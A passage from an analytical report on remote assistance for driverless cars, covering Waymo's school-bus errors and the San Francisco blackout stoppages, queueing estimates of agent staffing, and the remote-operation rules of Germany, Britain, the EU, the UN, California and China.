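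Three answers take longer than one, and Waymo measures its assistants by correctness and handling time, so it would have to allow more time for these questions or risk penalising careful staff. Its letter to the senator also describes "instant decertification for mistakes", followed by remedial training. This stops an assistant from immediately repeating an error, but the next assistant still receives the same question and picture.

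### Information that does not come through the cameras

Even with a second agent or a better question, remote assistance would still depend on the car's sensors. Waymo has worked on improving what the car can recognize. It met the Austin school district in December 2025 to review the collection of data on "various light patterns and conditions", according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Better recognition should reduce the number of doubtful cases, but the assistant would still have no independent view of the remaining ones.

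Koopman suggests that Waymo could have used online bus-tracking apps to avoid school buses altogether. The same data could also help at a stop. If they place a school bus on East Oltorf Street at 7:55 on a school morning, that is evidence against a remote assistant's "No", independent of both the assistant and the car's cameras. The district would have to share the data, and positions could be out of date. A replacement bus might not appear, so the car should use the data only as a reason to keep waiting, never as a reason to proceed.

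## The San Francisco blackout, when too many vehicles asked at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars encountered dark traffic lights across the city. Many sent requests to remote assistance to confirm that they could cross, and the agents could not keep up. Cars stood in traffic lanes and intersections while they waited.

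### From the first dark signal to the suspension

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. In some cases the car also sends an agent a request to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for a reply. *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution" and is now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

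Waymo (2026) described the day to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of two state agencies that license robotaxis.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 pm | Cars detect the first dark signals and cross them without notable problems |
| 3 pm | Waymo begins returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual level, and answers take longer |
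| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service and steps up its efforts to park or recall the cars |
| The next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

Waymo does not explain why the requests surged only after five hours. Night fell at about that time, and traffic may have become heavier. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and Waymo counts those crossings as successes. It does not say how long the cars waited before crossing, so some could have waited several minutes.

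The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which was the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

### 1,593 stops by at most 829 cars

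The figure of 1,500 almost certainly counts stops, not vehicles. Waymo's filing lists 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, which the commission defines as stops of at least 120 seconds from which the car cannot continue without outside help. Only 829 Waymo cars drove in the area during those hours, so they averaged almost two stops each. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put Waymo's San Francisco fleet at about 1,000 cars.

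Not all of the 1,593 stops happened at dark signals. Waymo says that some came from ordinary congestion, and that only a manual review could show whether a car needed help. The count also leaves out stops of less than two minutes and does not distinguish a two-hour stop from a two-minute one.

In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. That leaves at most 63 stops for manual retrieval, which fits SFCTA's figure. A Waymo spokesperson gave a slightly different breakdown in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), saying that roadside crews or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and first responders moved two cars.

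Nobody has published how many cars blocked a lane at the same moment, or for how long, though an ambulance crew would need to know both. Waymo told the commission on 9 January that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo released the total number of stops three weeks later, but at a city hearing in March it still declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

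### Whether the mobile network failed

Axios reported in December that the outage had also knocked out cellular networks, and experts suspected that the cars had lost contact with their agents. The law scholar Smith raised the same possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* and labelled it speculation.

The evidence suggests that the backlog stopped the cars, rather than a network failure. Waymo's agents received a surge of requests, so messages from many cars were getting through. Waymo did not mention a network failure in its filing. A Waymo car that loses its connection should look for a place to pull over, but these cars stood at intersections, as they do when waiting for an answer. Some cars may still have had poor coverage, and Waymo has not published its connection logs.

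If the backlog was the cause, better mobile coverage would not have helped. In that case, a working link may also have left some cars in a worse place than a broken one would have, because a car pulls over when it loses its link but stays at the intersection while it waits for a free agent.

### Why 70 agents are usually enough

About 70 agents are normally plenty for Waymo's 3,000 cars. For example, if each car sent one request every half hour and an agent needed 20 seconds to answer (both figures are invented), the fleet would send 100 requests a minute and keep about 33 agents busy.

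Call centres plan their staff with the Erlang C formula, which gives the probability *P* that a caller cannot get an immediate answer:

*P* = *W* / (*S* + *W*), where *W* = (*Aᴺ*/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *A*)

*N* is the number of agents, and *A* is the average number of agents that the requests would keep busy. *S* is the sum of *Aⁱ*/*i*! for *i* from 0 to *N* − 1. When *A* = 33.3, fewer than one request in 100 has to wait with 50 agents, and practically none with 70.

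The formula assumes that requests arrive independently of one another and that *N* is larger than *A*. If the work exceeds what the staff can do, the queue has no stable length.

*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) applies this method to the whole United States. If every vehicle were automated, needed help once every 397 hours and occupied an operator for five minutes each time, 19,072 operators working in shifts could support all American driving. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment, and if all of them needed a remote driver at once, the national workforce could not serve even that city. Goodall was writing about governments that might immobilise cars deliberately, but a blackout would create the same shortage.

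The problem also grows with the fleet. When requests are independent, a large pool of agents needs relatively little spare capacity, because cars usually need help at different times. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) examines what happens when requests arrive in large batches. The workload then jumps with each batch and falls as the agents work through it. Doubling the batch size roughly doubles the number of agents needed.

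Their batches come from a single car that sends many simulated versions of the road ahead for people to judge, but they also mention disasters as a source. In San Francisco, the batch came from a power cut that left hundreds of cars needing an answer to the same question. In functional safety terms, the power cut was a common cause. It raised the demand for agents while the agents, their consoles and the cars were all working.

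### A queue of waiting cars

This example is illustrative and does not reconstruct Waymo's queue. Suppose 1,000 cars are driving in a blackout. After each answer, a car drives an average of three minutes before it reaches another dark signal and sends another request. An agent needs 20 seconds per request, so 70 agents can answer 210 requests a minute.

At first, the 1,000 cars send 333 requests a minute, 123 more than the agents can answer. A waiting car sends no new request, so demand falls as the queue grows. The queue levels off when the cars still driving send requests only as fast as the agents can answer them.

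With 70 agents, this happens when 630 cars are driving, 70 are getting an answer and 300 are waiting. The queue nearly reaches 300 cars within ten minutes, and each car then waits 300/210 ≈ 1.4 minutes on average.

All 70 agents would be free for San Francisco only if cars in other cities sent no requests. If 2,000 cars elsewhere each sent one request every half hour, they would occupy 22 agents. Waymo also passes each request only to an agent certified for that type, which further reduces the number available. Waymo has not said how many agents could answer questions about dark signals.

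| Agents able to answer | Answers per minute | Cars driving | Cars waiting for an agent | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (everyone on duty) | 210 | 630 | 300 | 1.4 min |
| 48 (22 busy with other cities) | 144 | 432 | 520 | 3.6 min |
| 35 (half are certified) | 105 | 315 | 650 | 6.2 min |
| 20 (fewer than a third are certified) | 60 | 180 | 800 | 13.3 min |

Cutting the number of agents from 70 to 35 more than quadruples the wait. A company that knows only its total staff could therefore badly underestimate the delay.

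The queue also normally stays short because the ADS resolves most requests before an agent replies. But Waymo says its cars wait for the agent at dark signals, so the ADS apparently was not resolving the one type of request that hundreds of cars were sending.

Fairly small changes would remove the queue. Each car in the example needs an agent for 20 of every 200 seconds, so 70 agents can serve 700 cars without a backlog. The operator could therefore clear the queue by taking 300 of the 1,000 cars off the road. All 1,000 could keep driving if each needed help every four and a half minutes instead of every three. A real operation would need some margin because requests do not arrive evenly.

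### Cars that block one another

The example doesn't account for how the cars affect each other. In videos from the blackout, Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and a resident told Fortune about five Waymo cars crowding the intersection outside his apartment.

Suppose five cars are waiting in a line and all send a request at once. The fifth car cannot use an answer until the four in front have left, and by then the traffic has changed, so it has to send another request at the stop line. The same applies to every car except the first, so the five cars need nine answers instead of five. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can create "spiraling delays" beyond those that a shortage of staff would cause. An operations centre that answered the front car first would get more cars moving with the same number of agents.

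The blackout also overloaded Waymo's hotline for first responders, which firefighters can use to ask for a stalled car to be moved. City dispatchers called it 31 times, the head of the city's emergency department says in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The fire department's deputy chief told the hearing in March that firefighters cannot always get through, and that remote staff sometimes cannot move the car.

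Roadside crews are also limited. If each retrieval takes half an hour in gridlocked streets, ten crews need more than three hours to retrieve 63 cars. Waymo's plan for a stuck car goes from the agent to the hotline to the crew, and a city-wide event fills all three queues at once.

### Safe for one car, unsafe for the street

Waiting is a reasonable fail-safe response for one car at a dark signal. It avoids a collision with cross traffic that the ADS may have misjudged, and other drivers can usually get past. As with the steering motors discussed earlier, whether the response counts as fail-safe depends on where engineers draw the boundary of the system. If the system is the whole fleet, waiting can create unreasonable risk even though every car behaves as designed.

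This difference affects emergency crews most. In Austin, the blocked ambulance looked for another route. Suppose an ambulance has three possible routes, and stopped cars block each one independently 1% of the time. All three are then blocked on one trip in a million. If stopped cars block each route 30% of the time, all three are blocked on 27 trips in 1,000. A 30-fold increase in the chance that each route is blocked makes it 27,000 times as likely that the ambulance has no open route.

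Engineers applying ISO 26262 rate hazards for one vehicle at a time, so the standard does not lead them to this problem. A city-wide blackout is rare for any single car, which lowers the exposure rating, and a stationary car seldom injures anyone severely. A manufacturer could follow the procedure correctly without considering what happens when 300 cars stop together.

Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, identify a similar gap in the minimal risk condition, which assumes that surrounding traffic can adapt to a stopped vehicle. They collected incidents in which it could not, including one in 2023 when about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach. They propose cars that understand gestures and spoken instructions from police officers and others at the scene. This would help an officer clear one intersection, but during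 a blackout few streets have an officer present.

Smith has argued for four years that SAE International should set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. In Smith's view, a car that pauses in an active lane until remote help arrives, where a human driver would not, is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4. By that standard, Waymo's cars depended on the remote human more than their classification suggests. Waymo could reply that almost all the stopped cars eventually drove on by themselves, but many may have done so only after an agent answered.

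### Waymo's explanation and the city's complaints

Waymo blames the scale of the outage and the resulting spike in requests, and has apologised to the city. It now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there receive the reason for the dark signals and send fewer requests. At the hearing in March, its representatives said they had also improved staffing for major incidents, trained hotline staff and introduced a way to prioritise urgent problems.

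The regional marker is the most promising of these measures because it reduces the number of requests cars send. It covers only blackouts, so it would not help with an earthquake that leaves debris in the streets. It also removes a human check from thousands of crossings at once, so Waymo has to be sure its cars can judge dark intersections without it. If somebody marks the wrong region, every car in it will become less cautious.

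Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Waymo lacked the capacity to help so many cars at once, and Koopman thought it should have suspended service as soon as the problems began. He also called the failure "entirely foreseeable", according to Smart Cities Dive. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, made the same point to Axios, saying that "California loses power all the time".

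The criticism that Waymo suspended service too late is persuasive. It did so about 55 minutes after requests surged, whereas the queue in the example nearly reaches its full length after ten minutes. But an earlier suspension would have helped only if the cars had parked nearby, because a car driving to a depot still meets dark traffic signals and sends requests.

The roles of management and software are harder to separate. Waymo's engineers designed the cars to send a request and then wait, which determined how many requests arrived. Its managers decided how many agents were on duty and when to end the service. More staff, fewer requests or a limit on waiting could each have shortened the queue, but only staffing is purely a management decision.

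The city complains that it cannot check any of this. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to tell the supervisors the ratio of remote operators to cars or when it would increase its capacity. In its letter to Senator Markey two weeks earlier, Waymo had treated such ratios as confidential but had given the two numbers needed to calculate the overall ratio. The supervisors still could not learn how many agents were on duty at 5 pm on 20 December, how many of them could answer the type of request the cars were sending, or how many more could have started work within minutes.

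Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, told the hearing that the company forecasts demand in detail and can add agents to match. A colleague could not say how many extra people Waymo had hired for surges. Even a large reserve of agents is of little use if they take an hour to start work.

### Other fleets that stopped together

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, China. Police received the first reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global (2026), and attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure. No one was injured. Reuters (2026) reported the next day that the cause was still under investigation.

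Some passengers were stranded in the middle of fast-moving traffic. AP describes one who was told on screen that staff would arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed the emergency button, was told that staff were on their way, and eventually got out alone. A five-minute wait may be realistic when one car breaks down, but with 100 cars and, say, 20 crews that need 20 minutes for each, the last passengers wait well over an hour.

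In San Francisco, the shared cause was outside the fleet and the cars could still drive, whereas the police statement on Wuhan points to a failure within Apollo Go's own system. Advice from remote agents would have been of little use in Wuhan if the cars could not act on it, so recovery there was probably limited by the number of people who could reach the cars on the road.

San Francisco had another mass stoppage on 4 July 2026, after Waymo had introduced its remedies. More than 30 of its cars got stuck in the only parking area for the fireworks show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). The mayor wrote that other cars had stopped in traffic lanes and trapped the city's shuttle buses. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) adds that some cars ran out of charge.

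A remote agent cannot guide a car with an empty battery out of a traffic lane. A long jam drains many batteries over the same few hours, so it can disable many cars at once, as a blackout does. The traffic lights were not the problem on 4 July, so the new blackout marker would not have applied. The president of the firefighters' union said that one hesitating car can stop all those in line behind it, the same blocking Smith had noticed in December.

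### What a fleet-level requirement would specify

A requirement for a fleet has to state what happens when hundreds of cars need help at once, as well as what each car does when it needs help. The San Francisco blackout suggests that this requirement should have three parts.

**Peak demand.** The company would name the worst event it plans for, such as a power cut across a third of a city at rush hour, and estimate the number of requests per minute. It would then show that enough certified agents could start work before a queue builds up. In the example, 1,000 cars need about 100 agents plus a margin, or a way to request help less often.

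This is more useful than a fixed ratio of agents to cars. Waymo points out that its cars need help less and less often per mile, so a ratio that is right today may be wasteful next year. The same ratio would be far too low in a blackout. Koopman and Cummings propose extra permit conditions for fleets above a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, and Cummings wants federal rules to guarantee backup remote staff. A threshold makes sense because the number of simultaneous requests grows with the fleet, but it should apply to the number of cars in one city, since those are the cars a single blackout can stop.

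The company could also limit demand by withdrawing cars when its staff are overstretched, as Zoox does. In a blackout, the cap on cars in service would have to fall automatically as the queue of requests grows, because the queue may form faster than managers can decide.

The time limit on waiting for a remote operator should apply to nearly every request, including those at the busiest time, because a yearly average would hide long waits on a single evening. The limit also has to depend on where the car is. A car at the kerb can wait for many minutes, while one in an intersection may block someone in less than a minute. In related work, Colley and colleagues concluded that the number of cars an operator can manage at once depends largely on how long a car may be neglected and whether other operators can take over missed requests.

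When the time runs out, the car must stop waiting and clear the road, as Aurora's trucks do when they pull off the freeway. At a dark signal, a city car could treat the intersection as a four-way stop and cross if its sensors have a clear view, turn into a quieter street, or pull over before the intersection. It should not enter the intersection unless it can leave without help.

A car's default behavior must not depend on the overloaded agents. California's new rules require companies to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order, according to The Robot Report. A car could receive that direction in time and still be in the zone much later if it needs an agent's confirmation at every dark traffic light on the way out.

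Pulling over has its own risks, as the Cruise crash showed, so a car that may have hit someone should stay where it is. The 829 cars in the blackout area would also have needed 5.4 km of free kerb, at about 6.5 m per parking space, in a city where parking is scarce. A company that relies on parking its fleet would have to agree with the city beforehand on places the cars can reach without crossing the whole blackout area.

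## What laws and industry rules require of the remote human

Current rules deal mainly with single vehicles, not with fleets like the one that stopped in San Francisco. They mostly require the vehicle to stop safely without help, and are much less specific about how quickly or accurately a remote person must respond once it has stopped.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has separate rules for vehicles that drive themselves and vehicles that a remote person drives. The Act on Autonomous Driving, which took effect on 28 July 2021, added self-driving vehicles to the Road Traffic Act. According to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (2024), an ordinance known as the AFGBV completed the framework on 1 July 2022. The Act and the ordinance are both binding. The AFGBV, as published on Verkehrslexikon, covers operating permits, the approval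 of operating areas, registration and market surveillance.

Under sections 1d and 1e of the Road Traffic Act, an autonomous vehicle must put itself into a minimal risk condition if it has a technical fault, reaches the limits of its system or loses its radio link. It must also be able to drive without anyone constantly watching it. A manufacturer therefore cannot get approval by arguing that a remote person would stop the car.

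Under the Act, the remote person is a "technical supervisor", who does not drive but can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres. If a parked van blocks the lane and the car could pass it only by crossing a solid line, the car must stop, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The car must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and refuse it if it would endanger anyone.

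German law requires driverless cars to be able to reject dangerous advice from a remote human. American companies describe this ability as a feature of their cars. The German requirement might not have stopped the Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin, because a car can reject such advice only if it detects the danger.

Under German law, the supervisor must contact the passengers immediately after a stop and take the steps needed to protect traffic. The law therefore relies on the supervisor to deal with a car that has stopped in a dangerous place, but not to bring the car to a halt.

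### Germany's remote drivers

A second ordinance covers cars that a remote person steers, whether or not they have an ADS. The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), or StVFernLV, has been in force since 1 December 2025 and expires on 30 November 2030. Until the end of 2026, authorities can also permit remote driving under older exemption rules.

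The remote person is legally the driver, so safety depends on that person as long as everything works. If the link is lost or any system relevant to driving fails, the car must detect the failure and reach a minimal risk condition by itself without endangering other road users. The remote driver may bring the car to that condition instead only at the edge of the approved operating area.

The car's automation must also act as a fallback for the remote driver, which reverses the usual arrangement in a robotaxi. Remote drivers take a breath alcohol test before each shift, and the control station continuously checks that they are present and attentive. If a driver leaves the seat or does not react to warnings, the car must stop itself.

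In *Teleoperated driving*, the law firm Bird & Bird criticised an earlier draft of the ordinance because it apparently required only a standstill after a lost link. The final ordinance defines the minimal risk condition more strictly, as a standstill in the safest possible place, with the hazard lights on and due regard for the traffic situation. Simply braking in the lane will often not meet this definition.

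However, the ordinance also allows the car to make this stop with driving functions below the level that the Road Traffic Act requires for highly automated driving. Brettin and colleagues consider such a stopping system effectively Level 4. A simpler system probably could not choose a safe place on a busy road. It might manage on a quiet street with a wide shoulder, so whether it is adequate depends heavily on the approved operating area.

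The manufacturer must resolve this conflict in a safety concept that follows ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The ordinance requires redundant data transmission but does not assign an ASIL to the link, so the question that the German expert group raised in 2023 remains open. Within the car, the emergency braking assistant must not be functionally identical to the system that brings the car to a minimal risk condition. On motorways, the same applies to the lane-keeping assistant.

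After such a stop, remote driving may resume only when someone has identified and corrected the cause. A car stranded in an area without mobile coverage therefore has to wait until the connection returns or somebody gets in and drives it away.

### A delay limit that slows the car

The StVFernLV limits the total delay to 0.2 seconds. This is the sum of the time from the camera capturing an image to its full display on the operator's screen and the time from the operator's control input to the command reaching the car's actuators.

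If the total delay *t* exceeds 0.2 seconds, the remote driver has to slow down. The permitted speed is the one at which the car travels no further during the longer delay than it previously did in 0.2 seconds:

*v*ₙₑw = *v* × 0.2/*t*

At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.78 m in 0.2 seconds. If the delay rises to 0.25 seconds, the limit falls to 40 km/h. It would fall to 33 km/h at 0.3 seconds and 20 km/h at 0.5 seconds. If the delay is still too long when the car reaches the lower speed, the calculation is repeated from that speed. A constant delay of 0.25 seconds therefore reduces the limit from 50 to 40, then to 32 and about 26 km/h, and eventually almost to a standstill.

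This reduction in speed is far more than the car needs to make up for the extra stopping distance. Suppose the remote driver reacts in one second and the car brakes at 3 m/s². At 50 km/h, an additional delay of 0.05 seconds lengthens the stopping distance by 0.7 m, while slowing to 40 km/h shortens it by about 15 m. Delay also makes steering harder, which is a stronger reason to slow down. A car that keeps slowing in fast traffic can become a hazard, so the ordinance requires the remote driver to take the traffic into account when reducing speed.

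The German figure of 0.2 seconds is a cautious choice within an uncertain range. The experiments described earlier do not establish that remote driving becomes dangerous at that point, so a speed limit that falls gradually suits the uncertainty better than an abrupt ban on driving.

### Britain's definition of autonomous travel

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A car that needed a remote person to watch the road and brake in time would not meet this definition, but a car that stops and sends questions to a remote assistant could.

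The Act also provides for licensed operators of vehicles that have nobody in charge on board. These operators are responsible for dealing with problems during a journey. The full scheme still depends on further regulations, and in 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the scheme in the second half of 2027.

Two non-binding guides from BSI, the British standards body, give more technical detail. BSI Flex 1886 covers remote operation systems. It calls for an on-board response when the link fails and cautions that stopping in a straight line may not be enough. The simulated rear-end collisions described earlier support this caution. According to Brettin and colleagues, the guide still treats reliance on the connection as an open research question. BSI Flex 1887 covers the people who operate the vehicles.

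### The European Union and the United Nations

Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets the EU's binding rules for approving the automated driving systems (ADS) of fully automated vehicles. It allows for a "remote intervention operator", but this person may not drive, and the ADS must keep performing the driving task. The regulation defines a minimal risk manoeuvre, as quoted by Brettin and colleagues, as one that minimises risk "by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition". It therefore treats the minimal risk condition as safe by definition, an assumption that Stolte and colleagues reject.

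In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for vehicles with an ADS, setting common safety requirements and a shared validation method (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026)). The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185 and a global technical regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN Regulation covers cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

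A UN Regulation binds only the countries that apply it, and a global technical regulation takes effect when countries write it into their own law. UN Regulations adopted in June usually enter into force the following January, so Regulation 185 will probably not apply anywhere before early 2027.

The forum's working group lists remote assistance among the subjects that the original versions do not address (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*). The new rules therefore let an approval authority assess how the ADS drives, but they include no common test of how well a remote assistant must respond to it. Negotiators were still amending the fallback requirements in the final version (GlobalAutoRegs).

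In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of automated-vehicle safety, praises the UN rules for not favouring any particular technology or use. This helps manufacturers that want to sell one system in many countries. But how well a remote assistant works depends on staffing, training and local traffic law, which vehicle tests cannot fully cover. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

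### California's two kinds of remote staff

California updated its binding rules on 28 April 2026 and is phasing some of them in (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026)). The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted SAE International's distinction between remote drivers and remote assistants.

California requires remote drivers to have a state permit, a driving licence held for at least three years and a largely clean driving record (California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*). Remote assistants need only a valid licence and training for each type of request they answer. The DMV had proposed permits for assistants too, but dropped the idea after companies objected. It reasoned that assistants do not drive and that individual permits would be a burden because staff often change jobs (California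 DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*).

That reasoning is sound about the permit. A permit mainly lets the state check someone's driving record, which is little evidence of whether that person can recognise a school bus's signals on a screen. But the Austin case shows that an assistant who doesn't drive can still cause a vehicle to move dangerously. A test of how accurately assistants answer difficult requests would address this risk more directly than a permit or a licence.

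Both kinds of remote staff must be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there. A remote stop command could have shortened the dragging in the Cruise crash, but the rule does not specify how soon a person must start watching.

The rules are less clear than Germany's on whether safety may depend on the remote person. Companies seeking a permit for driverless testing must certify that their vehicles meet SAE Level 4 or 5, where the ADS must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. To offer commercial service with such vehicles, they must describe how the vehicle can stop safely if the ADS fails, including by moving away from the traffic lanes where practicable.

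California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists fallback by a remote driver as one possible response when a vehicle leaves its operational design domain (ODD). The article defines a fallback-ready user as someone in the driver's seat, which excludes the remote users that SAE International has allowed at Level 3 since 2021. Read together, these provisions let a company include a remote driver in its response to an ODD exit, but the vehicle still needs a way to stop if its automated driving system fails.

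Companies must also describe what the vehicle does if its link is lost or degraded, and certify that they monitor it through a redundant network. The rules do not require them to demonstrate a safe stop at every point where the vehicle accepts remote help, which the teleoperation ODD would require.

### Proposals in Washington

On 31 March 2026, Senator Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate how companies use remote assistance. He acknowledged that remote staff are not inherently unsafe and may be an important redundancy, but objected that companies' policies differ widely and that outsiders cannot assess them. The Office of Senator Markey announced a bill that would set standards for staff location, delay, qualifications and reporting.

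A separate proposal for driverless trucks, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require all remote assistants, remote drivers and dispatchers to be in the United States or its territories (Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026)). Germany already has such a rule for remote drivers. Keeping staff in the country slightly reduces transmission time and makes it easier for authorities to inspect a centre or question an operator. It would not have prevented the wrong answer in Austin, because the agent who gave it was in Michigan.

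A discussion draft of the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require a new kind of federal vehicle safety standard. The act would be the first federal statute devoted to the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*.

### Voluntary standards and the Waymo audit

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, has published a best practice for remote assistance that reserves the driving task for the ADS. Companies that follow it use people to advise the vehicle, not to steer it or brake for it in an emergency. The practice is voluntary, but California's binding list of what a safety case must cover draws on AVSC's best practices, as the California DMV acknowledges.

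TÜV SÜD's 2025 audit of Waymo against this practice is useful evidence that the company trains its staff and organises their work as it says. But a company can follow a good procedure and still give a wrong answer, as Waymo's agent did in January 2026.

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Under UL 4600, a developer that relies on people for safety must include them in the argument and support the claims it makes about them. The standard does not set a performance threshold for remote operators.

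This would expose most of the weaknesses described so far if it were applied strictly. If a developer claimed in its safety case that an assistant will correct the car's mistakes, an assessor could ask how often the assistant is right in scenes the car misreads, and how long the answer takes during a blackout. The outcome depends on how firmly the assessor pursues these questions, since the developer chooses the claims and gathers the evidence.

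### Where the rules contain numbers

Germany's ordinance specifies much more about remote drivers than California does about either kind of remote staff.

| Subject | Germany: remote drivers | California: remote drivers | California: remote assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 0.2 s in total, then a lower speed | No limit | No limit |
| Time to answer a vehicle's request | The person is already driving | No limit | No limit |
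| Vehicles per person | One at a time | No ratio | No ratio; the company explains its staffing |
| Minimum age | 21 | None beyond the licence | None beyond the licence |
| Driving licence | Held for three years without interruption | Held for three years | Valid at present |
| Fatigue | Rest periods and attention monitoring | The company assesses the risk; working-hour limits for heavy trucks | No specific rule |
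| Top speed | 80 km/h | No specific limit | Not applicable |

The difference is partly justified because a remote driver steering at 50 km/h needs up-to-date video and can watch only one road, while an assistant telling a stopped car which lane is closed can tolerate a longer delay and help many cars in turn. But California sets no delay limit for remote drivers either, even though they do the same task as remote drivers in Germany.

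Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies seeking or renewing a driverless testing permit for lighter vehicles to certify that their remote staff answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. The staff must also know the vehicle's situation. The time limit addresses long waits on hold, such as those during the San Francisco blackout, but it doesn't cover how long the car takes to move, so a company could comply while its car is still blocking a fire engine.

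China's Ministry of Transport issued trial guidelines in December 2023 that allow fully automated taxis to operate in designated areas with remote safety officers if the city government agrees. There must be at least one officer for every three vehicles. At that ratio, Waymo's 3,000 cars would need 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70.

Under the Chinese ratio, the 1,000 cars in the blackout example would have had 333 agents, about three times as many as they needed. On the ordinary day in the earlier example, only about 33 of the 1,000 people on duty for the whole fleet would have been busy.

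### Flexible rules or fixed limits

The California DMV makes the clearest official case for flexibility. It says that no single safety standard covers automated driving and that developers use several recognised methods, so it requires each company to explain which standards it applied and how its evidence supports the safety case. This accommodates both a truck that pulls off the freeway by itself and a city taxi that requests remote guidance around traffic cones. A company can also improve its system without waiting for the state to revise a numerical requirement.

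Requirements should also be flexible because the same delay or staffing level can be harmless in one service and dangerous in another. The Office of Senator Markey's *Remote Assistance Investigation Report*, although critical of the companies, argues that requirements should depend on how autonomous a vehicle is, with much stricter safeguards when nobody is on board than when a safety driver sits behind the wheel.

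The main argument for fixed limits is that outsiders can check them. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the variation in network delays indicates that companies decide for themselves how much delay is unsafe. A company that chooses its own threshold can raise it when the network performs badly or staff are scarce. German authorities can compare stored driving data with the 0.2-second limit, whereas California's department would first have to ask the company what limit it had set.

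California's flexible approach also gives the regulator less to examine. The department asks for only a description of the evidence behind a safety case, because the full evidence may be too technical and voluminous. It dropped a proposal to require companies to submit a modified safety case within ten business days of a material change. It can request more information and consult outside experts, but it must first know that something needs investigating.

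A fixed limit set at the wrong number can block a safe service or give false confidence in a dangerous one. Fixed limits can also restrict business models for reasons only loosely connected to safety. For example, the StVFernLV requires the vehicle's keeper to employ the remote driver, and Bird & Bird's *Germany* objects that private owners therefore cannot hire an outside service to drive their cars remotely.

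Germany's ordinance has an expiry date, which reduces the risk of being stuck with a poorly chosen numerical requirement. Each keeper of a remotely driven vehicle must also commission independent research into its effects on traffic and on the remote driver, and into whether the requirements are suitable. The final report is due 36 months after registration. For a car registered in December 2025, the deadline is December 2028, almost two years before the ordinance expires.

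Fixed limits make the most sense where the danger is similar for every company, such as steering by delayed video or leaving an ambulance crew on hold. Staffing for remote assistance varies too much for a single national ratio of staff to vehicles, but a regulator could ask each company to propose its own maximum waiting time and error rate, then make those figures conditions of its permit. German authorities can already attach conditions when they approve an operating area for remote driving, such as requiring a safety driver in the car for a set period.
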